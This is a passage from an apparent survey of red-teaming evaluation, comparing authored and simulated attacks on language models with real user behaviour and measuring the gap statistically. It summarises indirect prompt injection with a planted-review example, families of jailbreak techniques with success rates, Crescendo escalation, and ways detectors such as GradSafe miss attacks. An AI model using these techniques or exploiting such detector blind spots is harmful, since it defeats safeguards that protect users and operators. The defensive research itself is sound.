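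*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has less social variety. Eight models took turns playing scammer and target in 18,648 simulated dialogues in English and Chinese, each at most ten turns long. About 4% to 5% of the scams succeeded. The ten types of scam were based on cases that China's Ministry of Public Security had published, and the target was always the same unspecified "ordinary user".

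The scammers created a sense of urgency in 78% of the English material and 51% of the Chinese. No people took part, so this gap is evidence only of how the models write in the two languages, not of a cultural difference. Some dialogues also ended early because of a model's safety training. If this happened more often in one language, it would also make the remaining dialogues differ.

Yuan and colleagues concede that relying on Chinese cases may introduce regional bias but argue that scammers everywhere use authority, urgency and emotion. That may be true of the basic methods, but a system has to recognise them in practice, where the supposed authority may be a police officer in one place and a religious leader in another. Yuan and colleagues also point out that age, financial knowledge and technical experience affect how easily people fall for scams, which a single generic target can't reflect.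 The fraud benchmark by He and colleagues covers the same two languages.

### English, Tamil and Tanglish

Keeping the scenario the same can still be useful, because it lets researchers compare languages without changing anything else. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026) does this with Sarvam-105B, a model from India. It studies indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that a model has to process. For example, a product review might contain a sentence telling the kettle shop's chatbot to answer only "blue kettle", and an employee unaware of the instruction might then ask for a summary of the review. The attack comes from the review, so the user isn't trying to manipulate the chatbot.

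Madhusudhanan prepared eight scenarios and checked the English, Tamil and Tanglish versions by hand. Madhusudhanan used four scenarios in a pilot and four in a follow-up, and registered the plan for the follow-up in advance. Each group of four contained a plain instruction to do something else, a false claim of authority, an attempt to take over the answer to a task and an attempt to extract a planted secret.

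Each version ran under four conditions. One had no attack, and another gave the attack's instruction through a trusted channel, to check that the model could follow it. The other two contained the attack, one with the model's step-by-step reasoning off and one with it on. Of the 96 attempts, 94 produced a response. An attack succeeded only if the model's output matched the attacker's text exactly.

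In the pilot, 5 of 12 attacks succeeded without reasoning and 1 of 11 with it, so reasoning seemed to help the model resist. Four new scenarios from the same author reversed this result in the follow-up, where 2 of 12 attacks succeeded without reasoning and 3 of 12 with it.

The model's reasoning was a better indication of what it would do. Madhusudhanan labelled the visible reasoning without seeing the outcomes. In 17 cases the reasoning included a plan to ignore the hidden instruction, and the model then completed the task correctly. In three it included a plan to follow the instruction, and the model did so. But the reasoning was missing in four of the 24 attempts, including one in which the attack succeeded.

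Over both groups of scenarios, attacks succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. Madhusudhanan rightly declines to rank the languages. Even if all the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap between English and Tamil at least this large about one time in six. The attempts also weren't independent, because each scenario was tried twice in each language with the same text. A single scenario that happened to be easy in English and awkward in Tamil could account for much of the gap. If the difference between Tamil and Tanglish is real, it matters a great deal, because a suite translated only into standard Tamil would miss it.

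The study also used the same eight situations in every version, so it varied language but not culture or social position. Madhusudhanan recommends a larger study with more scenarios written by independent authors, several models, repeated runs and more than one bilingual annotator.

### Teenagers and simulated teenagers

Bullying is a good subject for studying how well models portray people in unequal positions, because it involves bullies, victims and bystanders. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten group chats among young people with 120 chats written by models. The results can't show how well models imitate jailbreakers, because a bully who wants to humiliate a classmate has different aims from a user who wants a forbidden answer from an AI.

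In the human chats that Kazemi and colleagues call "authentic", young Italians role-played bullying on WhatsApp in assigned roles. Translators later put their 2,192 messages into English. Each chat began with one of four situations: a boy invites classmates to his ballet performance, a student reports others for bringing cigarettes to school, a parent's complaint leads to more homework, or an awkward dance video spreads online.

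GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each wrote 40 chats based on the same situations. The prompt described a victim, two bullies and four supporters on each side. If a model refused, the researchers repeated the prompt until they had enough chats.

The researchers compared nine features. For each role, they measured its share of the messages, the toxicity of those messages according to an automatic classifier, and how often the role gave orders or made accusations, apologised or defended someone, joked, swore, and used words such as "I" and "you". They also compared the types of abuse and how toxicity rose and fell during a chat.

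The models got the broad pattern right. Each role's share of the messages was about right, though the list of characters in the prompt probably helped. Bullies gave orders and made accusations more often than victims, as they had among the young people (9.05% and 4.84% of messages). Bullies and their supporters were also more toxic than victims. General insults were the most common type of abuse.

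The details were much less accurate:

| | Young people | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' use of "I" and similar words | 7.58% | 10.98% | 13.02% | 9.65% |
| Victims' use of "you" and similar words | 5.69% | 2.54% | 1.53% | 3.30% |
| Apologies or defence by victims' supporters | 24.68% | 71.01% | 99.06% | 80.72% |
| Jokes by bullies | 13.33% | 10.7% | 3.09% | 5.56% |
| Jokes by victims' supporters | 5.41% | 0.14% | 0% | 0.10% |
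| Correlation of toxicity over time with the human chats | – | 0.55 | −0.33 | 0.49 |

Human victims used "you" more than three times as often as the victims Grok wrote, which suggests that they answered back more. Their supporters sometimes joked and were the most likely of all the roles to give orders or make accusations. The supporters the models wrote did little except defend someone. A chatbot trained to recognise bullying from model-written chats might mistake a victim who answers back for a bully.

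GPT-4o used very little profanity, while Grok's bullies swore over four times as often as the human bullies. Grok's reported rate is 37.64 swear words per 100 words, high enough to raise doubts about the counting. Kazemi and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the closest match on swearing, but Grok is closer on both of their distance measures. Those measures compare how swearing is divided among the roles, so a model that swears far too much can still score well.

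Toxicity in the human chats was high early, peaked again around the middle and then declined. In Grok's chats, it tended to move in the opposite direction. Llama came closest to the human level of toxicity and GPT-4o to the human timing, but no model matched both.

Three researchers, one from social science and two from computer science, then rated excerpts of 20 messages without knowing who had written them. They marked whether each excerpt contained cyberbullying and rated three aspects of its realism from 1 to 5:

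| | Young people | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained cyberbullying | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted the scenario | 4.73 | 4.57 | 4.94 | 4.74 |
| Plausible behaviour for each role | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.71 | 4.40 |
| Plausible exchange between teenagers | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.04 | 4.36 |

Raters found Grok's characters more plausible in their roles than the young people, even though the characters who supported victims defended someone in almost every message. The raters were adults judging how teenagers talk, and they may have been comparing the characters with a stereotype of a bully or a loyal friend. Researchers who check written attacks only by asking experts whether they look realistic could make the same mistake.

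Most ratings were 4 or 5, so small differences between the averages mean little. On the three scales, the raters agreed hardly more than they would by chance, according to a standard measure of agreement. Kazemi and colleagues prefer a different measure, which gives high agreement because it allows for ratings bunched at one end. But raters who give almost everything a high score can agree without distinguishing good imitations from poor ones.

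The comparison also uses only ten human chats. Experts labelled the types of abuse in those chats, while GPT-4o labelled the types in the generated chats, which may explain some of the differences between types. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better or refuse more often.

### Who took part and what the rules allowed

Recruiting people who speak another language produces original attacks in that language, but the attacks depend on who takes part and what task they are given. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, researchers at Sapienza University of Rome recruited 48 master's students from a seminar course on AI and robotics. In two-hour sessions, the students attacked Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. They wrote mainly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

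The researchers sorted the students' techniques into seven families, using categories from earlier studies and adjusting them to fit the attacks:

| Family | General idea | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Uses a role, a story or an apparently harmless context | 696 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | Sets another aim against the model's rules | 624 | 11.9% |
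| Cognitive overload | Hides the request in a complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Prepares the request with false premises or gradual steps | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding | Disguises the wording | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access | 100 | 11.0% |

Impersonation or fiction appeared in 51% of the conversations, but most conversations had several labels, so this isn't its share of all the techniques. Similarly, half of Hu and colleagues' collection used a respectable frame such as journalism or fiction. But the two sets use different categories, and researchers chose the goals in both, so the similar figures are not evidence that half of real attackers do this.

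The students' background may partly explain the mix of techniques. Role play was the most common single technique in combined attacks, with 331 uses, and in 240 of these the students asked the model to act as a different kind of AI. AI students may well know this approach from jailbreaks that circulate internationally, so many of the ideas in these Italian-language conversations may not be particularly Italian. A fraudster who has never read a jailbreak forum might rely more on a false emergency.

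The tasks also gave students little reason to use some kinds of persuasion. The nine goals included getting biased answers, making the model invent facts and finding out a hidden word. A student would find it hard, for example, to justify asking for a hidden word by claiming a family emergency. Each conversation contained about three adversarial messages on average, and two hours left little time to build trust. The students could try ready-made automated attacks but not develop their own. Different tasks could have produced a different mix of attacks from the same students, just as a change in the payment rules changed the mix at DEF CON in 2024.

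The researchers also tested whether a description of the seven families would help GPT-5 recognise attacks. It detected 65.9% of 91 successful attack conversations without the description and 78.0% with it. But these conversations came from the same contest that had helped shape the families. They were also all attacks, so the test couldn't show whether the description had made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. Even with the description, GPT-5 missed about a fifth of the attacks, and without a matching English test nobody can tell whether language was the reason.

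### More prompts or more authors?

A developer who wants more variety could generate thousands of extra prompts or find more people to write them. The case for more people is partly statistical, because attacks by one author tend to have similar results. If each author writes m attacks and there are n in total, they give about as much information about the average success rate as this number of independent attacks:

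Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how much more alike the results of one author's attacks are than the results of different authors' attacks. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if each author's attacks all have the same result.

Suppose ρ is 0.2 and ten people write 20 attacks each for the kettle shop. Those 200 attacks are equivalent to about 42 independent ones. If the same ten people write 200 attacks each, the 2,000 attacks are equivalent to only about 49. If 100 people instead write two attacks each, the 200 attacks are equivalent to about 167.

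The formula also applies to scenarios. Yuan and colleagues had 18,648 dialogues but only ten types of scam. If ρ within each type were just 0.05, the dialogues would estimate how often scams in general succeed about as precisely as 200 independent ones. The full set is still useful for comparing models on those ten types.

This is a good argument for more authors, but it doesn't show which authors to choose. A hundred students from the course in Rome would give a more precise result than ten, but they would still all be AI students. They might also copy the same well-known jailbreaks, which would raise ρ and reduce the benefit of adding authors. Developers would gain more by recruiting people who differ in the ways the developers want to test, and letting them choose the situation as well as the wording. A Tamil speaker who only translates the marketing-student attack can add little about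 how people in Chennai ask for a discount.

Extra prompts are the better choice when the developer already knows what is missing. If a suite has no Tanglish, a bilingual writer could quickly adapt 200 existing attacks. Comparing each adapted attack with its original would make it easier to tell whether Tanglish itself causes problems.

Some social situations are hard to cover with either method. Researchers have worked with 15- and 16-year-olds to write cyberbullying conversations, under ethical safeguards. But they could hardly ask someone in acute distress to show how they would pressure a chatbot into breaking its rules, and a calm person playing that role may behave differently. Recorded conversations might contain real examples, if the people in them had agreed to let anyone study what they wrote.

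## How can the distance between authored and real attacks be measured?

The kettle shop's authored attacks differ from its customers' messages in spelling, language, excuses and much else. The shop can't tell from a list of differences how far apart the two sets are overall, whether this year's suite is closer to the customers' messages than last year's, or whether the differences affect how many discount codes the chatbot gives away. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats a match between test inputs and real inputs as a minimum requirement for any claim about how a system will behave after release. Several statistical methods can measure that match, though researchers developed them for other kinds of data.

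### Sorting conversations by behaviour

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared real users with simulated ones in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 10,000 English conversations from WildChat, half about coding and half about writing. For each one, a simulator received a summary of the real user's goal and pursued it in a new conversation with an assistant. The simulators' instructions mentioned that people make typing errors, tend to be lazy and reveal information gradually. The comparison had four steps.

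1. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation on six facets. Four of them cover how users make requests, respond to the assistant, give background information and express themselves. The other two, DAMSL and SGD, are existing schemes for labelling what each message does, such as asking for information or rejecting a suggestion. The model had to leave out subject words such as "Python", so that two people who behaved alike would get similar descriptions whatever they were working on.

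2. A second model turned each description into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Similar descriptions get similar numbers.

3. An algorithm sorted the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

4. The researchers compared the share of real conversations in each cluster with the share of simulated ones.

### Missing behaviour and invented behaviour

To illustrate the last step, suppose the kettle shop has found its customers' manipulation attempts, and these and the authored attacks fall into four clusters. The last column gives the share of attempts in each cluster that get a code.

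| Cluster | Share of real attempts | Share of authored attacks | Attempts that get a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story, such as being a student | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1% |
| Claim that a colleague approved it | 0.30 | 0.24 | 2% |
| Demand mixed with a real complaint | 0.20 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Offer to drop a refund in return | 0.10 | 0.01 | 30% |

Let P(c) be the real share of cluster c and Q(c) the authored share. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL, is

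Forward KL = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the shop, this gives

0.40 ln(0.40/0.70) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.24) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) = 0.351

Forward KL is large when customers often do something the suite rarely contains, so it detects behaviour missing from the suite. The last two clusters contribute most to it here, although they make up only 30% of real attempts.

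Backward KL swaps the two sets:

Backward KL = Σ Q(c) × ln(Q(c) / P(c)) = 0.246

It detects invented behaviour, which is common in the suite but rare among customers. Most of the shop's 0.246 comes from the excess of cover stories.

Forward KL becomes infinite if the suite leaves out a kind of attack that customers use, and backward KL becomes infinite if the suite contains a kind that customers never use. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JS, avoids this by comparing each set with the average of the two, M(c) = (P(c) + Q(c)) / 2:

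JS = ½ Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) / M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) × ln(Q(c) / M(c)) = 0.068

JS divergence ranges from 0, when the two sets have identical cluster shares, to ln 2 (about 0.693), when they have no cluster in common. Missing and invented behaviour both increase it, but the value doesn't show which of them caused the distance.

### The distance between 24 simulators and real users

Mehri and colleagues applied these measures to 24 simulators. They also compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, which shows how large a distance to expect when nobody is simulated. The table gives the JS for a selection.

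| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators were much further from real users than real users were from one another. The distance between real users is small enough that chance could explain it. Two samples of n conversations from the same population, grouped into k clusters, will differ by chance by a Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence of roughly (k − 1) / 4n. With 5,000 conversations in each sample and 500 clusters, that is about 0.025.

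The distances varied a great deal from one facet to another. These are the JS scores for coding:

| Facet | Real users | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| Responses to the assistant | 0.032 | 0.302 | 0.408 |
| Background information | 0.029 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.417 | 0.356 |
| Function of each message (DAMSL) | 0.026 | 0.429 | 0.431 |
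| Function of each message (SGD) | 0.321 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

Simulators in general had the most difficulty with style and the two labelling schemes. The SGD scores are less trustworthy than the others. Two groups of real users differed by 0.321 on that facet, more than ten times what chance would produce, so the scores may reflect a fault in the labels or clusters as much as a difference between users.

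Mehri and colleagues also looked at which clusters were mostly real or mostly simulated. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at simulating users who reject a proposed solution, ask for an alternative or point out errors. It failed to reproduce people's terse, businesslike orders, and it produced too much friendliness and too many thanks and greetings. An authored attack suite with the same faults would have too few attackers who simply demand something.

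Many of the simulators were closer to one another than to people. About 30% of comparisons between simulators gave a JS below 0.10. Replacing GPT-5.4 with another model as the attacker may therefore add less variety than a developer hopes. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 only slightly reduced the distance from real users on coding, from 0.246 to 0.226, and mixing two similar simulators didn't help.

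To check whether the clusters made sense, the researchers showed 15 computer science graduate students 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The ranking of simulators stayed much the same when the researchers used other embedding models, other clustering methods and from 50 to 2,000 clusters. These checks support the ranking more than the distances, which depend on how finely the researchers divide up behaviour.

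The published KL scores aren't on the same scale as the JS scores. JS can never exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL scores. GPT-5.4's KL scores on coding are 0.261 forward and 0.265 backward, so its JS should be at most 0.13, about half the published figure. Mehri and colleagues smoothed the shares to avoid dividing by zero, which probably shrank the KL scores. Readers can still compare simulators on the same measure.

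None of these conversations were attacks, so the results can't show how far a simulated manipulator is from a real one. Part of the measured distance may come from the assistants, because the real users talked to OpenAI's models, the simulators talked to Qwen3.5, and people change their behavior depending on how an assistant behaves.

### Correcting a failure rate

The kettle shop can use the shares in the first table to see how much its choice of attacks distorts the result. On the authored suite, the chatbot gives out a code in

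0.70 × 1% + 0.24 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.0%

of attempts, and on real attempts in

0.40 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.10 × 30% = 6.0%.

The suite's rate is a third of the real rate because the suite has few of the attacks that work best. The shop can correct this without writing new attacks by weighting each attack by its cluster's share of real attacks divided by that cluster's share of authored attacks. A cover story then counts as 0.57 of an attack, and an offer to drop a refund counts as ten. The weighted average is 6.0%.

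The corrected rate of 6.0% is less precise than the uncorrected rate of 2.0%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points compared with about 1. In a suite of 200 attacks, only two would offer to drop a refund. If neither worked, the corrected rate would fall by 3 points, and if both did, it would rise by 7.

Reweighting fails if the suite has no attacks in a cluster. If the shop had written no refund offers, their weight would be 0.10 divided by zero, and there would be no results to weight. The other three clusters would contribute 3.0 percentage points. Refund offers make up a tenth of real attempts and could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Smoothing would replace the zero with a small number and let the shop calculate a divergence, but it wouldn't show how the chatbot responds to refund offers.

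The method also assumes that authored and real attacks in the same cluster succeed equally often. The kettle customer's complaint about a leak might work better than an invented complaint because it contains details the shop can verify. If so, the corrected rate would still be too low.

### Training a classifier to tell the two apart

A developer can train a classifier to predict whether a conversation is authored or real, which doesn't require choosing clusters. If the classifier does no better than chance on conversations left out of its training, it has found no difference between the two sets. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea to work by Friedman in the early 2000s. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) worked out its statistical properties in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*.

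The kettle shop would label 200 authored attacks "0" and 200 recorded attacks "1", shuffle them, train the classifier on half and measure its accuracy on the other 200. If the two sets came from the same source, the classifier would be right about half the time, and it would score above about 56% by chance only one time in 20.

A small test can easily miss a modest difference. If the classifier's true accuracy were 55%, the shop would have about a 41% chance of detecting the difference with 200 test conversations and 94% with 1,000, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the method as unsuitable for small datasets, because the conversations used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it. With very large sets, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. An accuracy of 50.3% would be enough with 100,000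 test conversations, although it would hardly matter in practice. The accuracy is therefore more useful to the shop than knowing whether the difference is statistically significant.

The proxy A-distance puts the same information on a scale from 0 to 2. If ε is the classifier's error rate on unseen conversations,

Proxy A-distance = 2 × (1 − 2ε)

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) explains that the classifier's error approximates a theoretical distance that is hard to calculate directly. An error rate of 50% gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives 2. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) points out that this scale has no natural threshold below which two datasets count as similar.

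Proxy A-distances also cluster near their maximum of 2. Mehri and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their behaviour embeddings, and these distinguished real users from simulated ones with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy. The corresponding distances range from 1.64 for the most realistic simulator to 1.99 for the least.

The classifiers also reveal a weakness in the clusters. The classifier for GPT-5.4 on coding was right 94.7% of the time, which by Fano's inequality implies a JS of at least 0.48 between the embeddings. The clusters gave only 0.248. Many real and simulated conversations in the same cluster must therefore differ in ways that the clusters don't capture, and reweighting attacks by cluster would not correct for those differences.

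### Formatting cues and shared subjects

A classifier may tell two sets apart for reasons that don't matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used classifiers to measure how realistic computer-generated photographs of bedrooms and faces were. The classifiers spotted the generated pictures almost perfectly, whether they looked good or terrible, because all of the generated pictures contained a faint checkerboard pattern. The scores became informative only after the researchers ran the pictures through a network trained on natural photographs, which made the test depend on the kind of features such photographs have.

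Authored attacks can also have superficial features that reveal their source. Every conversation in the Red Queen collection has five turns, so a classifier could recognise the collection by counting turns. Other collections may use curly quotation marks or always end with a full stop. A classifier that Fomin trained correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. The kettle shop could get a proxy A-distance close to 2 because its writers use capital letters and its customers don't, even if the chatbot responds to both in the same way.

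A measure can also understate the distance. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, the distance between users simulated by GPT-5.4 and real users on coding fell from 0.248 to 0.054. They attribute this to shared subjects and vocabulary. The simulators had been given the real users' goals, so a real and a simulated conversation about the same program looked alike even if the users behaved differently. An authored attack and a recorded attack that both request a discount code could look alike for the same reason.

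A developer can check for trivial cues by removing them and measuring the distance again. If standardising punctuation and capital letters removes most of the distance, it was mostly due to differences in typing. Those differences may still matter, since Shen and colleagues found that typing errors made one jailbreak prompt much more successful. The developer can test this by adding similar errors to the authored attacks and seeing whether more of them work.

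### A design for comparing attacks

Researchers could combine the best parts of these methods to study attacks. They would first match authored and recorded attacks by goal, language, length and date. Without matching, a large distance might only mean that the authored attacks are about weapons while most recorded ones are about sexual material. Dates matter because attackers change their methods when developers update a model, so a suite written in 2026 would probably differ from attacks recorded in 2023 even if it perfectly matched real attacks from 2026.

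Length is the hardest property to match, because brevity may be part of what distinguishes real attacks. If researchers keep only the authored attacks that are as short as real ones, they could remove some of the distance they want to measure, so they should publish the distance both with and without matching for length.

Exact matches may be scarce. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes tests for whether two datasets still differ after accounting for chosen features, such as goal and language. One version uses a classifier and estimated weights, similar to those in the kettle shop's correction. Estimating these weights well takes a lot of data.

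The authored and real attacks should also target the same system, because an attacker's second message depends on the first reply. If the model in the recordings is no longer available, comparing only the first messages would avoid this problem, but it would ignore everything that makes an attack multi-turn. The descriptions of behaviour would also need to change, because none of the six facets specifically covers false claims or reactions to a refusal.

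The comparison also needs a baseline, which is the distance between one set of real attacks and another. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people perform the same tasks, which showed how closely any simulator could be expected to match people. With recorded attacks, researchers could split the attackers into two groups and measure the distance between the groups' attacks. All of a user's attacks should go in the same group, because many people send the same prompt repeatedly. If copies from one user landed in both groups, the baseline would be too small and the authored attacks would look less realistic than they are.

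The groups should also be as large as the samples in the main comparison, with few enough clusters to keep chance differences small. Researchers with 500 attacks in each set might use 20 clusters, in which case chance would contribute a JS of only about 0.01. With 500 clusters, each set would average one attack per cluster, and even two samples of real attacks would look very different.

Finally, the researchers should report the distance separately from the change in failure rate, because the same distance can occur with any change. If the failure rates in the kettle shop's four clusters were reversed, so that cover stories worked 30% of the time and refund offers 1%, the JS would still be 0.068, but the suite would overstate the failure rate, giving 23.5% instead of 15.5%. If every kind of attack worked 2% of the time, both rates would be 2%. Mehri and colleagues didn't measure how the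 distance affects test results. They note that stress tests may need behaviour that real users rarely show, so a large distance isn't a defect in a test meant to find the worst an attacker can do.

Comparing three failure rates would show where a discrepancy comes from: the rate on the authored attacks, the same rate after reweighting, and the rate on the recorded attacks. If the shop's rates were 2.0%, 6.0% and 7.5%, the suite's mix of attacks would account for 4 points of the 5.5-point gap. The remaining 1.5 points would come from differences within the clusters, which changing the clusters' weights couldn't fix.

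All three rates must be measured with the same chatbot, instructions and judge. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on how testers elicit and score the harm as well as on the model. The samples must also be large enough to measure rare failures. Kaur calculates that seeing no failures in 520 prompts barely helps to distinguish a true rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. Finding no failures in two small sets would therefore be weak evidence that their failure rates are equal.

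### Finding the recorded attacks

The design requires someone to find a set of recorded attacks first. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, a detector as good as the one by Hu and colleagues would be wrong about 97% of the conversations it flagged.

For a million conversations, people could read all of the roughly 29,000 that the detector flagged, which would take about 480 hours at one minute each. They would disagree about some conversations, including the kettle customer's, but they could remove most of the false alarms. They could not recover the attacks the detector missed, which are unlikely to be typical because a detector trained on authored attacks is best at finding real attacks that resemble them.

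This makes the suite look more realistic than it is. Suppose the kettle shop's detector catches 95% of cover stories, 90% of false claims about a colleague, 50% of demands mixed with complaints and 10% of refund offers. The four clusters then make up about 50%, 36%, 13% and 1% of the attacks it finds. Forward KL falls from 0.351 to 0.102, and the reweighted failure rate is 2.9% instead of 6.0%. The shop would conclude that its suite was fairly close to reality, because the detector had missed most of the attacks that the suite lacked.

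A random sample of the unflagged conversations would reveal this bias if it contained enough attacks. But the detector would miss only 79 of the 1,000 attacks in a million conversations, and these would be among about 971,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read one in 100 of the unflagged conversations would read about 9,700 and find fewer than one attack on average. Each attack they did find would count as 100 in the estimate of missed attacks.

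The shop's sales records also show who used a discount code without being entitled to it. Tracing those codes back to conversations would uncover successful attacks however they were worded. It would miss every failed attempt, so the shop couldn't calculate a success rate from these conversations alone. But the shop could find out, for example, that people offer to drop refund requests in exchange for codes, and then write some attacks that do the same.

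## When do results fail outside the laboratory?

Researcher-written attacks can differ greatly from what customers send and still correctly show which of two chatbots is safer, so measuring the difference doesn't establish whether a test result is wrong. A more direct check is to run a system that did well in a laboratory test on more realistic data. Researchers have mostly done this with detectors, which are easier than chatbots to rerun on stored conversations.

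### Realistic legitimate conversations

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, kept the attacks the same and changed the legitimate conversations. They used GradSafe, an existing detector for single prompts. It adds the word "Sure" after the user's message and calculates how the model's internal settings would have to change to make that reply more likely. In a model trained to refuse, this change tends to be much the same for any harmful request, so GradSafe gives a higher score the more closely the calculated change matches a stored average from known harmful requests.

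Sheta and colleagues scored each conversation up to three consecutive user messages at a time and kept the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user's messages together. The attacks were the 537 conversations in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. There were two sets of legitimate conversations: 183 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written on subjects such as cooking and travel, and 2,000 sampled from WildChat.

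| Scoring | Legitimate conversations | AUC | Wrongly flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three messages at a time | Synthetic | 0.98 | 874 |
| Three messages at a time | WildChat | 0.76 | 9,085 |
| All messages together | Synthetic | 0.98 | 1,530 |
| All messages together | WildChat | 0.74 | 9,065 |

The false alarms in the table come from thresholds that Sheta and colleagues chose using the synthetic conversations. If the kettle shop blocked every conversation such a detector flagged, it would turn away about nine in ten honest customers.

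The AUC of 0.76 makes the failure look much milder, since a random attack still outscores a random legitimate conversation about three times in four. But the threshold lay between the attacks and Gemini's tidy conversations, and most WildChat conversations scored above it. The threshold was also low because Sheta and colleagues chose it to best balance catching attacks against flagging correctly, on a set with about three attacks for every legitimate conversation. With so few legitimate conversations, false alarms had little effect on that balance.

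Changing the detector's threshold would help only to a limited extent. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of WildChat conversations, the detector catches 40% of the attacks when it scores three messages at a time and 51% when it scores each message separately.

The two sets differ in length as well as realism. Most of Gemini's conversations have two user messages, while Sheta and colleagues chose WildChat conversations that matched the attacks in length. A detector that keeps the highest score has more chances to wrongly flag a long conversation. If each score had a 2% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the detector would wrongly flag about 4% of conversations with two scores and 18% of those with ten. These extra chances can't fully explain the failure, because the version that scores all messages together has only one chance per conversation and failed just as badly. But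 length may affect that single score too. To separate the effects of length and realism, researchers would need synthetic conversations as long as the attacks.

WildChat also contains some jailbreaks, which Sheta and colleagues noticed in a manual check and left in. Flagging those is correct, but jailbreaks would have to make up most of the sample to explain a rate of 91%.

Detection became harder still when Sheta and colleagues replaced the human-written attacks with automated ones. They ran Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, on 200 harmful goals and kept the 149 conversations that succeeded. When the detector scored each message separately, the AUC against WildChat was 0.81 for the human-written attacks and 0.50 for Crescendo. When it scored three messages at a time, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.31. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually gives an ordinary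 conversation a higher score than an attack.

Crescendo's messages were neutral and formal, and most of the harmful material was in the target's replies, which this detector doesn't read. Many WildChat users write about sensitive subjects in stronger language. The formal tone that makes simulated users unrealistic may therefore help automated attacks pass as harmless. Length probably also contributed, because the Crescendo conversations averaged about three user messages, while the WildChat sample matched the human-written attacks in length, which were longer. A developer who switches from automated attacks to human ones can't assume the test has become harder.

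The results also depended on which model the detector drew its signals from. The figures above are for Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC for the human-written attacks was at most 0.59, and scoring all the messages together worked best, whereas it had worked worst with Llama.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied the threshold problem with more detectors. Four of them, including GradSafe, read a model's internal signals, and a fifth measures how unusual the text is. The researchers ran each detector on four models. They set every threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to real users' prompts from WildChat and a similar collection, ToxicChat.

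On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than the planned 5% of prompts. The MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the legitimate ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. At the higher rate, it would wrongly flag 2,720 out of 10,000 legitimate prompts instead of the planned 500.

Tehabsim and colleagues checked several possible causes. Each threshold came from only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance alone could have raised the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it produced fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

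Part of the problem for two of the detectors, MTK and a simple classifier, is that their stored examples of legitimate text included Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts got unusually low scores. But GradSafe had no such examples and still flagged between 7.8% and 30.4% of ToxicChat prompts. The most likely remaining cause is that real prompts differ from curated ones. Thresholds set on either of the two real-user collections worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

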